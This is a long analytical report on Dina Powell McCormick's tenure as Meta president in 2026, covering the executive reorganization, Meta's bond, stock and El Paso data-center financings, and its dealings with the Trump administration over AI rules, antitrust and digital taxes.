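It also gives her an easier case to make in Washington. Many voters see a data center as a large building that uses a lot of electricity, whereas a cement company that saves time with AI is a local success. She makes a similar argument about women, who are adopting AI more slowly than men, according to a study by the women's organization Lean In. She told Austin that giving a mother three hours of her day back would be "transformative".

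It is hard to tell whether the program works. Austin gives no figure for how many businesses have adopted AI because of it, and the 200 million businesses were on Meta's platforms before the program existed.

### The October 2026 reorganization

On 20 October Allen reported that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, would leave in 2027 after more than 15 years at the company. A spokesperson confirmed it the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Policy Chief To Leave After 15 Years*. Kaplan had been a deputy chief of staff in George W. Bush's White House. He built Facebook's U.S. policy team from scratch and defended the company's personalized advertising against regulators, starting in Europe. He was also one of Meta's main internal advocates for Zuckerberg's views on free expression.

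Meta is dividing Kaplan's work. Powell McCormick adds external affairs to her existing duties, and C.J. Mahoney, a former Trump trade official who became chief legal officer in January, gains policy responsibilities. Allen doesn't say exactly how the two jobs are divided. Most likely, she handles relationships with governments and communities while Mahoney handles the rules Meta has to follow. Mahoney had just led the settlement on teenagers' safety with attorneys general from 52 states and territories.

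Putting external affairs and infrastructure under one person makes sense because the two had become hard to separate. When Meta signed agreements with three nuclear energy companies in early January to help power its data centers, Kaplan was the executive it quoted in its news release. A governor deciding whether to support a new campus will ask about jobs and electricity bills, and its investors will ask whether the governor supports it. Powell McCormick can now deal with both the governor and the investors.

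The drawback is that external affairs covers much more than data centers. Kaplan spent years on privacy rules, advertising and online speech, but little in Powell McCormick's career prepared her for those subjects. Mahoney may handle most of them. If he doesn't, she will have to learn them while raising money for one of the largest construction programs in the world.

Hoffman (2026), in *Meta shifts policy chief ahead of US midterm elections*, placed the announcement in the context of the 3 November vote, in which Democrats looked likely to do well and then to examine technology companies more closely. A Republican policy chief would then be less useful. But Powell McCormick is a Republican too, and Kaplan is staying into 2027. If Meta mainly wanted better relations with Democrats, she was a strange choice. Earlier in the year, Meta promoted Brian Rice, a former aide to the Democrat John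 Kerry, to head of US government affairs, which fits that aim better.

An early example of her new duties is a request for a meeting about data centers from a newly elected governor, whom she did not name. Zimmermann (2026) reported the request two days after the election in *Meta president says governor-elect asked to meet about data centers*.

As of late November 2026, the main responsibilities closest to her own looked like this:

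| Area | Executive | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Investors and governments for AI infrastructure | Dina Powell McCormick | January 2026 |
| Long-term capacity planning and suppliers | Daniel Gross | January 2026 |
| Building and running data centers | Dave Brown, taking over from Santosh Janardhan | November 2026 |
| External affairs | Dina Powell McCormick, taking over from Joel Kaplan | October 2026 |
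| Legal affairs | C.J. Mahoney, who is also gaining policy duties | January 2026 |
| US government affairs | Brian Rice | Earlier in 2026 |
| Communications and public affairs | Tucker Bounds | September 2026 |

Bounds, a former spokesman for the Republican senator John McCain, has worked at Meta for more than a dozen years. His job and Rice's both appear to be part of external affairs, so they presumably report to Powell McCormick or will once Kaplan leaves. Some of the political staff work within Meta Compute itself. Rudl mentions two vice presidents for "Compute Initiatives", Michael Hacker, a former Democratic aide, and Josh Raffel, who worked in Trump's White House.

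### The parts of Meta she does not run

Alexandr Wang runs Meta's AI research. Zuckerberg made him the company's first chief AI officer in June 2025 and placed its AI projects under the new Meta Superintelligence Labs, as Fortune (2025) reported. Wang had previously led Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models. He was still chief AI officer in May 2026, according to JBizNews' *Meet Alexandr Wang, Mark Zuckerberg’s Right-Hand Man Unleashing AI Across Meta* (2026). The article's claim that nearly everything Meta does in AI runs through him is too strong, because he doesn't run the data centers. Wang's researchers use the computing power that Meta Compute provides, and Powell McCormick has no formal say in which models they build.

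Neither Meta's announcement nor Allen's account lists the apps or advertising sales among Powell McCormick's responsibilities. Meta had a chief product officer, Chris Cox, and a chief operating officer, Javier Olivan, well before she arrived. In July 2026 it also created the post of chief data officer and gave it to Alex Schultz, its longtime marketing chief, according to *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ: META) Appoints First Chief Data Officer In AI-Focused Leadership Overhaul* (Prior, 2026).

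### Is she the new Sheryl Sandberg?

Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer from 2008 to 2022, was the company's best-known executive after Zuckerberg. Her background and role resembled Powell McCormick's in some ways. She had worked in Washington, as chief of staff at the Treasury, and Zuckerberg relied on her for work that interested him less than the product did. For much of her time at the company she oversaw public policy and communications, which are close to the external affairs job Powell McCormick is now taking on.

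But Sandberg oversaw much more of the company. She built and ran the advertising business, and annual revenue grew from less than $300 million in 2008 to about $118 billion in 2021. She was also responsible for departments such as human resources. She sat on the board from 2012, whereas Powell McCormick left the board before becoming an executive.

Meta didn't create the president's job to fill the gap that Sandberg left. When she announced her departure on 1 June 2022, Zuckerberg said he did not plan to replace her role in the existing structure. Olivan became chief operating officer with a narrower, more internal job. In the same period, Janardhan took over Meta's infrastructure of hardware, networks and data centers, Business Insider reported.

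The biggest difference is that Sandberg had more control over what her success depended on. When advertising sales were weak, she could change the sales team or the way Facebook sold ads. Powell McCormick has to convince investors that Meta will still want its data centers, and be able to pay for them, many years from now. Whether it will depends mostly on the advertising business and Wang's models, neither of which she runs.

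## Has the appointment brought Meta new capital?

The case for putting Powell McCormick, a banker, in charge of Meta's search for capital rested largely on her contacts, which Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase had praised to Axios. On the day of the announcement, Martin Peers of The Information called the hire savvy because it strengthened Meta's political and financial connections, which he considered vital for AI development. He expected her Middle East contacts to "come in very handy".

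Both men spoke before she had done anything in the job. Dimon's bank also sells financial services to companies like Meta. By early May it was helping to lead the financing of Meta's next big data center, according to Catenaa, and Meta later named it as one of two financial advisers on the deal. Dimon may well be right about her, but most bankers would have been as complimentary about the new president of a company that was about to raise record sums.

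### The March meeting in New York

The best evidence of what she did next comes from a Financial Times profile of June 2026. According to du Bus's summary of it, Powell McCormick brought some of the world's most influential investors together in New York in March. The guests included representatives of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, and Blackstone and Brookfield, which both own large amounts of property and infrastructure. They were told that Meta was open to new kinds of financial partnership. The Financial Times describes her as leading Meta's turn to outside capital and as close to several large state investors in the Middle East.

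But du Bus mentions only one completed partnership, Hyperion, which Meta agreed to before it hired her. Austin, who profiled her a few weeks earlier, doesn't credit her with a specific financing either.

Meta didn't need Powell McCormick to introduce it to BlackRock, which had already bought more than $3 billion of the Hyperion bonds in October 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

### What Meta raised in 2026

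These were Meta's main financings between January and early December 2026. The bond figures come from *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (Reuters, 2026) and *메타, 미·유럽서 잇따라 회사채 발행⋯34조원 조달* (정, 2026). The other figures come mostly from Meta's announcements.

| Date | Financing | Amount | Investors | Site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Dollar bonds | $25 billion | Bond investors | None specified |
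| 28 July | Joint venture | $14 billion | BlackRock funds (80%), Meta (20%) | El Paso, Texas |
| 26 October | Common stock, with payment due by November 2027 | $25 billion | Institutions, Nvidia, AMD | None specified |
| 26 October | Preferred stock that converts into common stock | $12.5 billion | Institutions | None specified |
| 3 November | Dollar bonds | $15 billion | Bond investors | None specified |
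| 4 November | Euro bonds | €9 billion | Bond investors | None specified |

Nobody credits Powell McCormick with any of these deals in the announcements or press reports. No state fund appears among the named investors, although one could have bought bonds or shares, or invested through a BlackRock fund, without Meta announcing it. Meta almost certainly prepared the bond and stock sales after she arrived, because such sales usually take weeks to arrange. The El Paso talks may have begun before she arrived, but Meta and BlackRock gave no starting date when they announced the venture.

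El Paso is the only deal in the table that matches the job Meta described in January, which was to find partners to help pay for its infrastructure. Meta (2026) expects the campus to have 1 gigawatt of computing capacity and to start operating in 2028. BlackRock's funds and Meta share the development costs in proportion to their stakes, so the funds pay about $11.2 billion, slightly less than Meta's average monthly capex in 2026.

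In the announcement, Meta attributed its strategy of using capital partnerships to Meta Compute, which Powell McCormick co-leads. It quoted only Zuckerberg and Larry Fink, BlackRock's chief executive, and didn't mention Powell McCormick. Her absence is weak evidence that she played no part, because Meta didn't mention Susan Li, its chief financial officer, either.

The terms closely follow Hyperion's, including the ownership split, the four-year initial lease and the 16-year guarantee of the campus's value. The El Paso guarantee starts at about $13 billion, or 93% of the development costs, and decreases over time. Meta also agreed to pay for any overruns beyond 105% of the budget, according to InternetUA's *Meta залучає $12 млрд на дата-центр* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. The bondholders have no direct claim on the buildings, so Meta's promises matter more to them.

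Borrowing for Meta's El Paso data centre cost more than borrowing for Hyperion. *BlackRock raises $12bn for Meta's El Paso data centre* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BlackRock led the debt sale. The yield under discussion in July was above 7%, compared with 6.58% for the Hyperion bonds at issue. On $12.5 billion of debt, an extra 0.4 percentage points costs about $50 million a year. InternetUA attributes the increase to heavy borrowing by technology companies and a sell-off in AI-related shares, neither of which Powell McCormick controls.

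Meta raised less than the headlines about October's stock sale suggest. *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI* (Hoffman, 2026) reported that Meta was issuing new stock for the first time since 2013. A day later the total had grown to $97.5 billion, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Eyes Record $97.5 Billion Equity Raise to Fund AI Expansion* (2026). But $60 billion of that would come from non-voting shares that Meta plans to sell gradually on the stock market from 2027. Meta hasn't settled the timing or terms of those sales, according to KSL's *Meta eyes record $95 billion equity raise to fund AI expansion*.

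Another $25 billion is more certain, but Meta will receive it later. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, Powell McCormick's former employer, agreed to supply 40 million shares for investors to buy at $625 each. The banks may borrow these shares from existing holders. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026), Meta expects to receive about $24.9 billion when it settles with the banks, which it must do by 19 November 2027. The arrangement lets Meta fix a price now and issue new shares later.

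Only the preferred stock, which Meta priced on the same day (Meta, 2026), brings in cash without that delay. Meta said it would use the proceeds for "general corporate purposes", so it hasn't tied the money to data centers.

Orders for the common stock were about five times the amount on offer, and the 15 largest buyers took 70% of the shares, according to *메타, 자금조달 129조원으로 늘려⋯청약 5배 몰려 흥행* (정, 2026). Nvidia agreed to invest $3 billion and AMD $1 billion. Both sell Meta chips for its data centers, so some of the money Meta pays them comes back as investment. KSL noted that such circular flows worry people who follow the AI industry. If AI spending falls, Meta's suppliers would lose sales while their Meta shares lost value, leaving them less able to invest again.

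In November Meta sold bonds in euros for the first time (Business Standard, *Meta kicks off first euro bond sale in latest test*, 2026). Investors placed orders for €53 billion, breaking the European record of €31 billion set by the brewer AB InBev in 2016. The preferred stock and the two November bond sales together raised about $38 billion, roughly twice the largest cash shortfall that Meta's forecasts implied for the fourth quarter.

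Meta's outside financing for 2026 is about $99 billion, which includes stock that buyers will pay for later but excludes the planned $60 billion. The El Paso financing accounts for about 11% of the total. The rest is from bond and stock sales, which finance departments and banks handle routinely. For example, Meta asked Citigroup and Morgan Stanley to arrange calls with investors before the November bond sales, according to 金融界's *科技巨头继续密集“借钱”投AI* (2026).

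### Would the money have come anyway?

Meta was looking for outside money well before it hired Powell McCormick. In June 2025 it was seeking $29 billion from private capital firms, according to a Financial Times report that Fortune cited. By the end of that year it had agreed to the $27 billion Hyperion venture and sold $30 billion of bonds. Powell McCormick was a director for most of that period and may have given advice, but she had no executive job. Bloomberg's January report on her appointment noted that the new leadership group would take over a search for funds that Meta had already begun.

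Meta's competitors also raised large sums in 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent, increased its stock offerings to $84.75 billion months before Meta announced its own sale. In the week of Meta's November bonds, Oracle was raising about $20 billion in stock and bonds, and Alphabet was selling €6 billion of bonds, its second euro sale of the year. SpaceX arranged for an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo to buy AI chips and servers and lease them to SpaceX for about $40 billion.

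Alphabet is an imperfect comparison because it made a similar choice in 2023, when it appointed Ruth Porat, its chief financial officer and a former Morgan Stanley banker, as president and chief investment officer. Still, Meta probably didn't need a new president to reach investors who were financing nearly every large technology company.

Smaller companies had a harder time. In September CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner that is developing a data center for Meta, had to make big concessions to lenders even though Meta will be the tenant, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. Investors seem to trust Meta's own promise to pay much more than that of a weaker company building on its behalf, and a president's contacts can't do much to change that.

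If Powell McCormick's contacts gave Meta an advantage, it might show up as lower borrowing costs. In the euro sale, however, Meta offered a larger premium over benchmark interest rates than Alphabet did. 정 reports Bloomberg's view that even investors wary of AI found the yield hard to pass up, so the record orders partly reflect the high yield. Meta would probably have paid more than Alphabet whoever its president was, because Alphabet has a cloud business and Meta doesn't.

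The rating agencies judged Meta on its cash flow. S&P gave the company a negative outlook because it was unclear how long high capital spending and negative free cash flow would last, according to Now財經台's *【Meta發債】據報擬集資最多250億美元* (2026). Moody's was less concerned. It rated the November dollar bonds Aa3, its fourth-highest grade, and said it expected Meta to keep more cash than debt.

Wall Street analysts also focused on the returns from AI. The investment bank William Blair expected investors to keep questioning how Meta would pay for its plans, but believed the company would eventually build a profitable AI business.

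BlackRock's role in El Paso is the best evidence in Powell McCormick's favor. The firm attended her March meeting, and within about four months it had gone from holding Hyperion bonds to managing the funds that own most of El Paso. Meta said it chose BlackRock after "a highly competitive process". If the meeting attracted more bidders, Meta may have gotten better terms, though its bankers could have found bidders too. She seems likely to have helped with El Paso, but the size of any benefit is unknown because nobody has published the losing bids.

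It is also early to judge her work with governments and their funds, which Zuckerberg wanted her to do and which is the part of the job that most clearly calls for her experience. No state fund has publicly joined a Meta data center deal. The other two private firms at the March meeting, Blackstone and Brookfield, don't appear to have announced a venture with Meta either. But large infrastructure deals can take a year or more to negotiate, so an investor who first discussed the idea in March might not sign until 2027.

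### Renting out computing power

In June 2026, according to du Bus, Meta was still only considering whether to sell computing capacity in competition with Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Such a cloud business would reassure lenders.

The El Paso terms may allow Meta to sublet part of the campus. Meta called itself the "initial sole occupant", which suggests that others could move in later. If Meta needed only 700 megawatts there in 2033 and the lease allowed subletting, it could rent the remaining 300 megawatts to another company and recover part of its costs. Without that right, it would have to pay for space it didn't need, or leave and perhaps owe money under the guarantee.

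Dave Brown, whom Meta hired in July, had spent nearly 19 years at Amazon Web Services and helped launch EC2, which rents virtual computers to customers. (Prior wrongly calls him the division's chief executive.) Analysts at the investment firm Wedbush took the hire as a sign that Meta was serious about a cloud product. One of them, Matt Bryson, saw no indication that Meta was cutting its spending because it had too many data centers. But Wedbush also acknowledged that Brown might mainly improve the infrastructure Meta uses itself.

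Events since then fit the more ordinary explanation better. In November, Brown took over running Meta's own data centers. Meta earned all but $1.5 billion of its third-quarter revenue from advertising. The remainder includes headsets, smart glasses and paid business messaging, so any cloud sales must still be small.

Meta also rents computing power from other companies' clouds. These rentals are one of the main items in its future spending commitments, which totaled about $825 billion in October, according to KSL. Meta could sell some capacity in a few years, when its own campuses are ready. But while it is still renting on this scale, it probably has little to spare, and investors in El Paso can't yet rely on outside customers.

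### Money from Gulf states

State funds in the Gulf have hundreds of billions of dollars to invest and want a place in AI infrastructure, du Bus writes, and OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have been looking at similar sources of money. Gulf investment in Meta would raise a security concern, because the company holds personal data on billions of people, including critics of Gulf governments. In 2022 an American jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia after he passed on information about critics of the kingdom.

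But he had access to the data because he worked at Twitter, and a share in a data center wouldn't give an investor the same access. The El Paso venture owns the buildings and the equipment for power, cooling and network connections. Meta manages the property and will at first be the only occupant. A state fund in BlackRock's position would be a landlord, and landlords don't normally have access to their tenants' computers. The American government can also review foreign investments for security risks and block them, though it usually examines passive stakes less closely.

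Influence is harder to guard against. Gulf governments decide how Meta's apps may operate in their countries, and several want American chips and data centers there. A fund that has invested billions could ask Meta for help with such things without having access to its servers. In a July 2025 memo to staff, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that Gulf investment would probably enrich dictators and that the hope of more money could make their requests harder to refuse. He still favored seeking the investment because he thought Anthropic would otherwise find it much harder to keep up with the best AI companies.

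Meta can more easily turn down an investor who sets awkward conditions because it had orders for nearly six times as many euro bonds as it sold. It would have less choice if its plans for tens of gigawatts went ahead, since few investors can provide tens of billions of dollars at once. An investor's bargaining power would also depend heavily on the kind of investment. A fund that buys thirty-year bonds has little left to bargain with once it has handed over its money, while a partner that Meta wants for each new campus can ask for something every time.

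## Has the appointment improved Meta's standing with the Trump administration?

Meta was already on good terms with Donald Trump when it made Powell McCormick its president. The Wall Street Journal's *She Brought Meta and Trump Together* (2026) credits her with helping Zuckerberg win Trump's favor, and she spent much of 2026 with people close to Trump. But several of the federal policies that help Meta predate her appointment, and Zuckerberg was responsible for the company's biggest political success of the year. The administration was also still fighting Meta in court in the autumn, in two cases that concern no other company.

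### From suspension to settlement

Facebook suspended Trump on 7 January 2021, the day after his supporters attacked the Capitol, and restored his accounts two years later. He sued the company over the suspension in July 2021. In a book published during the 2024 campaign, he wrote that Zuckerberg would spend the rest of his life in prison if he did anything illegal to influence the election.

Meta changed course within about three months of Trump's election victory. It gave $1 million to his inaugural fund, and Zuckerberg dined with him at Mar-a-Lago, his Florida club. In the first week of January 2025, Meta replaced Nick Clegg as head of policy with Joel Kaplan, a Republican, and gave a board seat to Dana White, a friend of Trump's who runs the Ultimate Fighting Championship. On 7 January, Meta said it would replace outside fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, which users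 write and rate, and would relax its rules on some topics. The announcement appeared under Kaplan's name, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Joel Kaplan Plans 2027 Exit as Powell McCormick Adds External Affairs* (2026). Three days later, Meta disbanded its diversity programs.

On 29 January Meta settled Trump's lawsuit for $25 million, most of it for his future presidential library. Trump's case was weak because the First Amendment limits how the government can restrict speech, not how companies can, and a judge had already dismissed his similar suit against Twitter. Meta therefore seems to have settled more to improve relations with him than to avoid losing in court. X and YouTube also settled with him later that year, and YouTube paid almost as much as Meta.

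Powell McCormick was elected to Meta's board in April, three days before the company went on trial in a federal antitrust case. Fortune (2025) described her election as part of a wider effort in Washington, where Zuckerberg and his wife had just paid $23 million for a house. The article's photograph, from 22 March, shows her watching college wrestling in Philadelphia with Trump, Elon Musk and her husband.

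In September 2025, Zuckerberg sat next to Trump at a White House dinner and mentioned a $600 billion spending plan, which Meta formally announced that November. A microphone later picked up Zuckerberg telling Trump that he hadn't been sure which number the president wanted.

The Journal's claim could still be right if Powell McCormick helped informally, or as a Meta director from April 2025. But Meta made its biggest concessions while she was still working at BDT & MSD and had no formal role at Meta.

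### Two former Trump officials in a week

Meta hired C.J. Mahoney from Microsoft as chief legal officer on 6 January 2026, six days before it announced Powell McCormick's appointment. Mahoney had been deputy US trade representative in Trump's first term, and according to *Die neuen Powerplayer bei Meta* he played a leading part in renegotiating the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada. That experience is useful to Meta, which wants Washington to defend it against foreign taxes and regulations.

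The two appointments look like a political turn, though Mahoney's is weaker evidence of one than it seems because he replaced another former Trump official. His predecessor, Jennifer Newstead, was the State Department's legal adviser in the first Trump administration before she joined Facebook in 2019.

Trump welcomed Powell McCormick's appointment in a post, calling it "A great choice by Mark Z!!!" and saying that she had served his administration "with strength and distinction", according to TheWrap's *Meta Sets Former Trump Advisor Dina Powell McCormick as President*. The post shows that he likes her and was happy to say so publicly, but it didn't commit him to anything. Eight days later, his administration took a step that could lead to Meta losing two of its most valuable products.

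### Her contacts with the administration in 2026

The guests at the lunch Powell McCormick co-hosted for Meta in Washington in April included Kellyanne Conway and Sean Spicer, who both worked in Trump's first White House. A few days later, during King Charles's visit to the United States, she attended an education event at the White House with Melania Trump and Queen Camilla. Students there used Meta's headsets and AI glasses to explore historic landmarks, Austin reported. This was excellent publicity for Meta, but it came from the first lady's side of the White House, which has little to do with regulation.

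Powell McCormick's most important documented contact with the administration came during Trump's state visit to China in May. *Who was on Trump's plane to China?* (Chapman, 2026) lists 17 executives who joined the trip, based on information from a White House official. Sixteen were chief executives, including Musk, Tim Cook of Apple and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Powell McCormick was the only one who was not. The White House evidently accepted her in place of Zuckerberg, which few second-ranking executives could expect.

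Meta had a blocked acquisition to raise in Beijing. Late in 2025 it had agreed to buy Manus, an AI startup with Chinese origins, for $2 billion, but on 27 April 2026 Chinese regulators prohibited the deal and ordered Meta to unwind it. Caixin's *What's at Stake for the U.S. Executives on Trump's China Trip* (2026) described Manus as a likely priority for Powell McCormick. The trip gave Meta a chance to make its case, and perhaps a president willing to mention the matter, but the decision was up to the Chinese government.

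Larry Fink of BlackRock and Stephen Schwarzman of Blackstone were also in the delegation. Representatives of both firms had been at her March meeting in New York, so the trip also helped her fundraising work, whatever its effect on Meta's relations with Trump.

In September she was a guest at the Donald J. Trump Institute of Peace, the government-founded institute in Washington that the State Department had renamed after the president. *Die neuen Powerplayer bei Meta* presents a photograph of her there as proof of her excellent Republican contacts. Together, these appearances show that she is welcome in Trump's circle, but they are weaker evidence of influence because most were public events with many guests.

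### Zuckerberg's accord

The clearest sign of Meta's standing in 2026 came from a dispute over who should regulate AI. In August the White House was considering a national regulator similar to FINRA, a private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Trump phoned Zuckerberg in the week of 17 August, and Zuckerberg objected to the plan, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report. He argued that anyone appointed to the body should share the president's preference for light regulation, but he didn't ask Trump to drop the plan.

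Six weeks later, Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence after a lunch with technology executives on 29 September. In *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, Gold (2026) traced the idea to Zuckerberg. After talking to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who sat next to him at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before, Zuckerberg discussed principles with Huang and sent a draft to other executives. Huang helped win their support. Politico's sources called Zuckerberg the accord's chief architect, though two of them said Huang and administration officials had also shaped the text.

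The accord asks AI companies for four layers of safety controls but sets no deadline or penalties, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign it, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and that the industry might do more. *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Trump endorsed industry self-regulation on the day of the lunch.

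This was a success for Meta. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had been calling for more government oversight in the preceding weeks, and Trump instead adopted a text that a competitor had drafted. But Trump already favored the direction in which Zuckerberg was pushing. According to Axios reporting cited in Stanciuc's *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests* (2026), the administration wanted to let the industry write its own guidelines so that the United States would stay ahead of China. The success may also not last, because Trump was still open to some form of supervision at the end of September, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Trump considers creating committee to oversee AI sector* (2026).

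Powell McCormick may have helped prepare all this, since Meta hired her partly to keep Zuckerberg on good terms with the White House. But Trump phoned Zuckerberg directly in August, and the conversation with Johnson depended on where people sat at a dinner, so neither required an intermediary.

Access to Trump was also fairly common in the industry that week. Thirty-one people had accepted invitations to the lunch, including the heads of Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and AMD. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had dined privately with Trump two days earlier. Zuckerberg stood out because he had written the draft.

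### The case over Instagram and WhatsApp

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer law, sued Facebook in December 2020, at the end of Trump's first term. It argued that the company had bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 to remove rivals, and asked the court to make the company sell them. Zuckerberg reportedly lobbied Trump for a settlement, but the FTC went to trial in April 2025.

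In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled against the FTC, finding that it had failed to prove that Meta still held a monopoly, mainly because Meta now competed with TikTok and YouTube. On 20 January 2026, eight days after Powell McCormick's appointment, the FTC announced an appeal. Trump had dismissed the commission's Democratic members the previous spring, so only Republican commissioners were left to make that decision.

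The appeal depends on how to define the market. The FTC says Meta monopolizes "personal social networking services", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family. Meta replies that its apps have largely stopped serving that purpose. MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) reports the company's claim that friends' posts make up less than 15% of what users see in Facebook's feed and 5% in Instagram's. If most of the feed is video from strangers, TikTok is an obvious competitor. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, supported Meta in a brief to the appeals court.

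In October, the FTC was still pressing the court to reinstate its antitrust case against Meta, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). Meta has therefore gained nothing from the administration on the federal decision with the most at stake for the company. A judge ruled for Meta before Powell McCormick became its president, and her appointment didn't persuade the FTC to accept that ruling.

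Meta and the FTC are also in court over a $5 billion privacy settlement from 2020. The FTC proposed stricter terms in 2023, and Meta disputes the agency's power to impose them. In November 2026, a lawyer for Meta told a federal judge that only his court, not the FTC, had authority over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. The FTC under Trump inherited this dispute and could have dropped it with little downside.

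### State AI laws

Trump has done more for Meta on policies that affect the whole industry. Technology companies want a single set of national AI rules, preferably light ones, because complying with fifty different state laws is expensive. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill. Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome.

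The order gives Meta a powerful ally, but a president can't cancel a state law; only Congress or a court can. The order also asked officials to draft a national AI law that would override state rules, except in areas including child safety. That exception is a large one for Meta, because the states' claims over young users, which it settled in the third quarter of 2026, are among the most expensive legal problems it has had, and such a law wouldn't have prevented them.

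Powell McCormick was a director of Meta when Trump signed the order, and she resigned from the board eight days later. Meta had also been campaigning on the issue in other ways, including a political fund it set up in September 2025 to support state candidates of both parties who favor AI. OpenAI, Google and many investors were lobbying for the same policy, so neither Meta nor any one of its directors can claim much of the credit for the order.

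### Permits and power

In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up environmental reviews for data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of power and to make federal land available for them. In May he had ordered the nuclear regulator to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The nuclear order may matter more to Meta in the long run, because two of the three nuclear companies Meta signed with in January 2026 are developing new types of reactor.

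Both orders came before Powell McCormick's appointment and also apply to Meta's competitors. They have a limited effect on any one campus because Meta generally builds on private land, where local officials decide most zoning questions and state regulators decide how utilities may supply the power. Hyperion's electricity supply, for example, depended on Louisiana's utility regulator, which approved three new gas plants for it in August 2025.

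By September 2026 Trump was saying that technology companies would make communities happy about data centers. This supports the industry's plans but leaves the companies to persuade communities.

### Foreign digital taxes

Several countries charge large technology companies a digital services tax, usually 2% to 5% of the revenue they earn from local users. The tax applies to revenue, so a company owes it even if it makes no profit in the country. At Meta's 2025 operating margin of 41%, a 3% tax takes about 7% of the operating profit on the taxed revenue.

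This issue has the most direct link between a request from Meta and an action by Trump. According to *Zuckerberg kisses up to Trump by tapping insider for cushy gig*, from the partisan Democratic site Daily Kos, Zuckerberg raised his concerns about the taxes at a White House meeting in August 2025, and Trump afterward threatened tariffs on countries that impose them. The order of events doesn't prove that the meeting caused the threat. Trump had attacked such taxes since his first term, and in February 2025 he had ordered officials to prepare tariffs in response to them.

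Meta had already gained from the pressure by then. India abolished its 6% tax on online advertising in April 2025. Canada dropped its 3% digital tax at the end of June, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Britain, France and Italy still had digital taxes at the end of that year. Powell McCormick's work as president did not contribute to the early gains, and Zuckerberg was again the person involved in the one episode where somebody at Meta seems to have influenced Trump. Mahoney, a trade lawyer, is probably the executive best qualified to work on the remaining taxes.

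### Did Meta buy access?

Daily Kos argues that the appointment continues a pattern that began with the donation to Trump's inaugural fund and the end of fact-checking. Clegg makes a broader charge in The News International's *Silicon Valley’s political turn* (2026), saying that technology companies, including Meta, have adopted the politics of Trump's movement for "self-interested" reasons. Clegg isn't neutral, because he lost influence in that turn, but he knows how Meta's leaders make such decisions better than almost any other critic.

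The argument is fairly strong. Trump often settles policy himself, over the phone or at a meal, so a company gains by employing people whose calls he will take. Powell McCormick worked for him, knows his daughter and son-in-law well, and travels with him. Meta could have hired a banker with Gulf clients who had never worked in the White House. Her pay of about $18 million a year is also low for what was at stake. Meta spends roughly that much on capex every hour and ten minutes, so the hire would pay for itself if it led to even one minor federal decision in Meta's favor.

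In the January announcement, Zuckerberg gave a different reason for appointing Powell McCormick, saying that her experience "at the highest levels of global finance" and her relationships around the world made her uniquely suited to the job. When Austin asked how she reconciled her earlier work for women and minorities with Meta's decision to end its diversity programs, she replied that Meta had always believed in women's economic empowerment. She didn't say whether the decision had anything to do with Trump.

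Her career supports Meta's account. She ran Goldman's business with state clients for five years, much longer than she worked for Trump, and she came up through the Bush administration, not Trump's movement. Meta also had other routes to the president before it hired her. Zuckerberg spoke to Trump directly, White was a friend of Trump's, and Kaplan had been a Republican insider for decades. If Meta had wanted only another lobbyist, it would not have needed to make her president or put her in joint charge of its data centers.

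She has also worked with Democrats, although the evidence is more limited than her supporters suggest. At the April lunch she interviewed John Fetterman, a Democratic senator from Pennsylvania, and called him a dear friend. Fetterman has broken with his party on several major issues, so their friendship is weak evidence of how other Democrats see her. Meta's hiring of Michael Hacker from TikTok for Meta Compute is better evidence, because he once advised James Clyburn, one of the most influential Democrats in the House. But Meta has also brought Patrick Trueman, who worked on Trump's campaign, into its Washington lobbying office. *Die neuen Powerplayer bei Meta* concludes that the company wants to look only a little more bipartisan.

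The two explanations overlap. A Gulf state fund's investment may face a US security review, and Meta would need US permission to export chips if it wanted to build in the Gulf. A financier who can talk to both the fund and the White House is therefore more useful than two people who can each talk to one. Meta probably hired Powell McCormick because she can talk to both, and it would be surprising if her standing with Trump had played no part.

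Meta's critics have a weaker case if they mean that it bought favorable decisions. The administration's policies on state laws, permits and foreign taxes helped Meta, but they also helped Google and Microsoft. The administration kept fighting Meta in the disputes that involved no other company, over Instagram and WhatsApp and over privacy. Some favors could be hidden, since agencies don't usually announce a decision not to open an investigation. The FTC could also still settle. But so far Meta seems to have gained access rather than favorable decisions, and it gained much of that access before January 2026.

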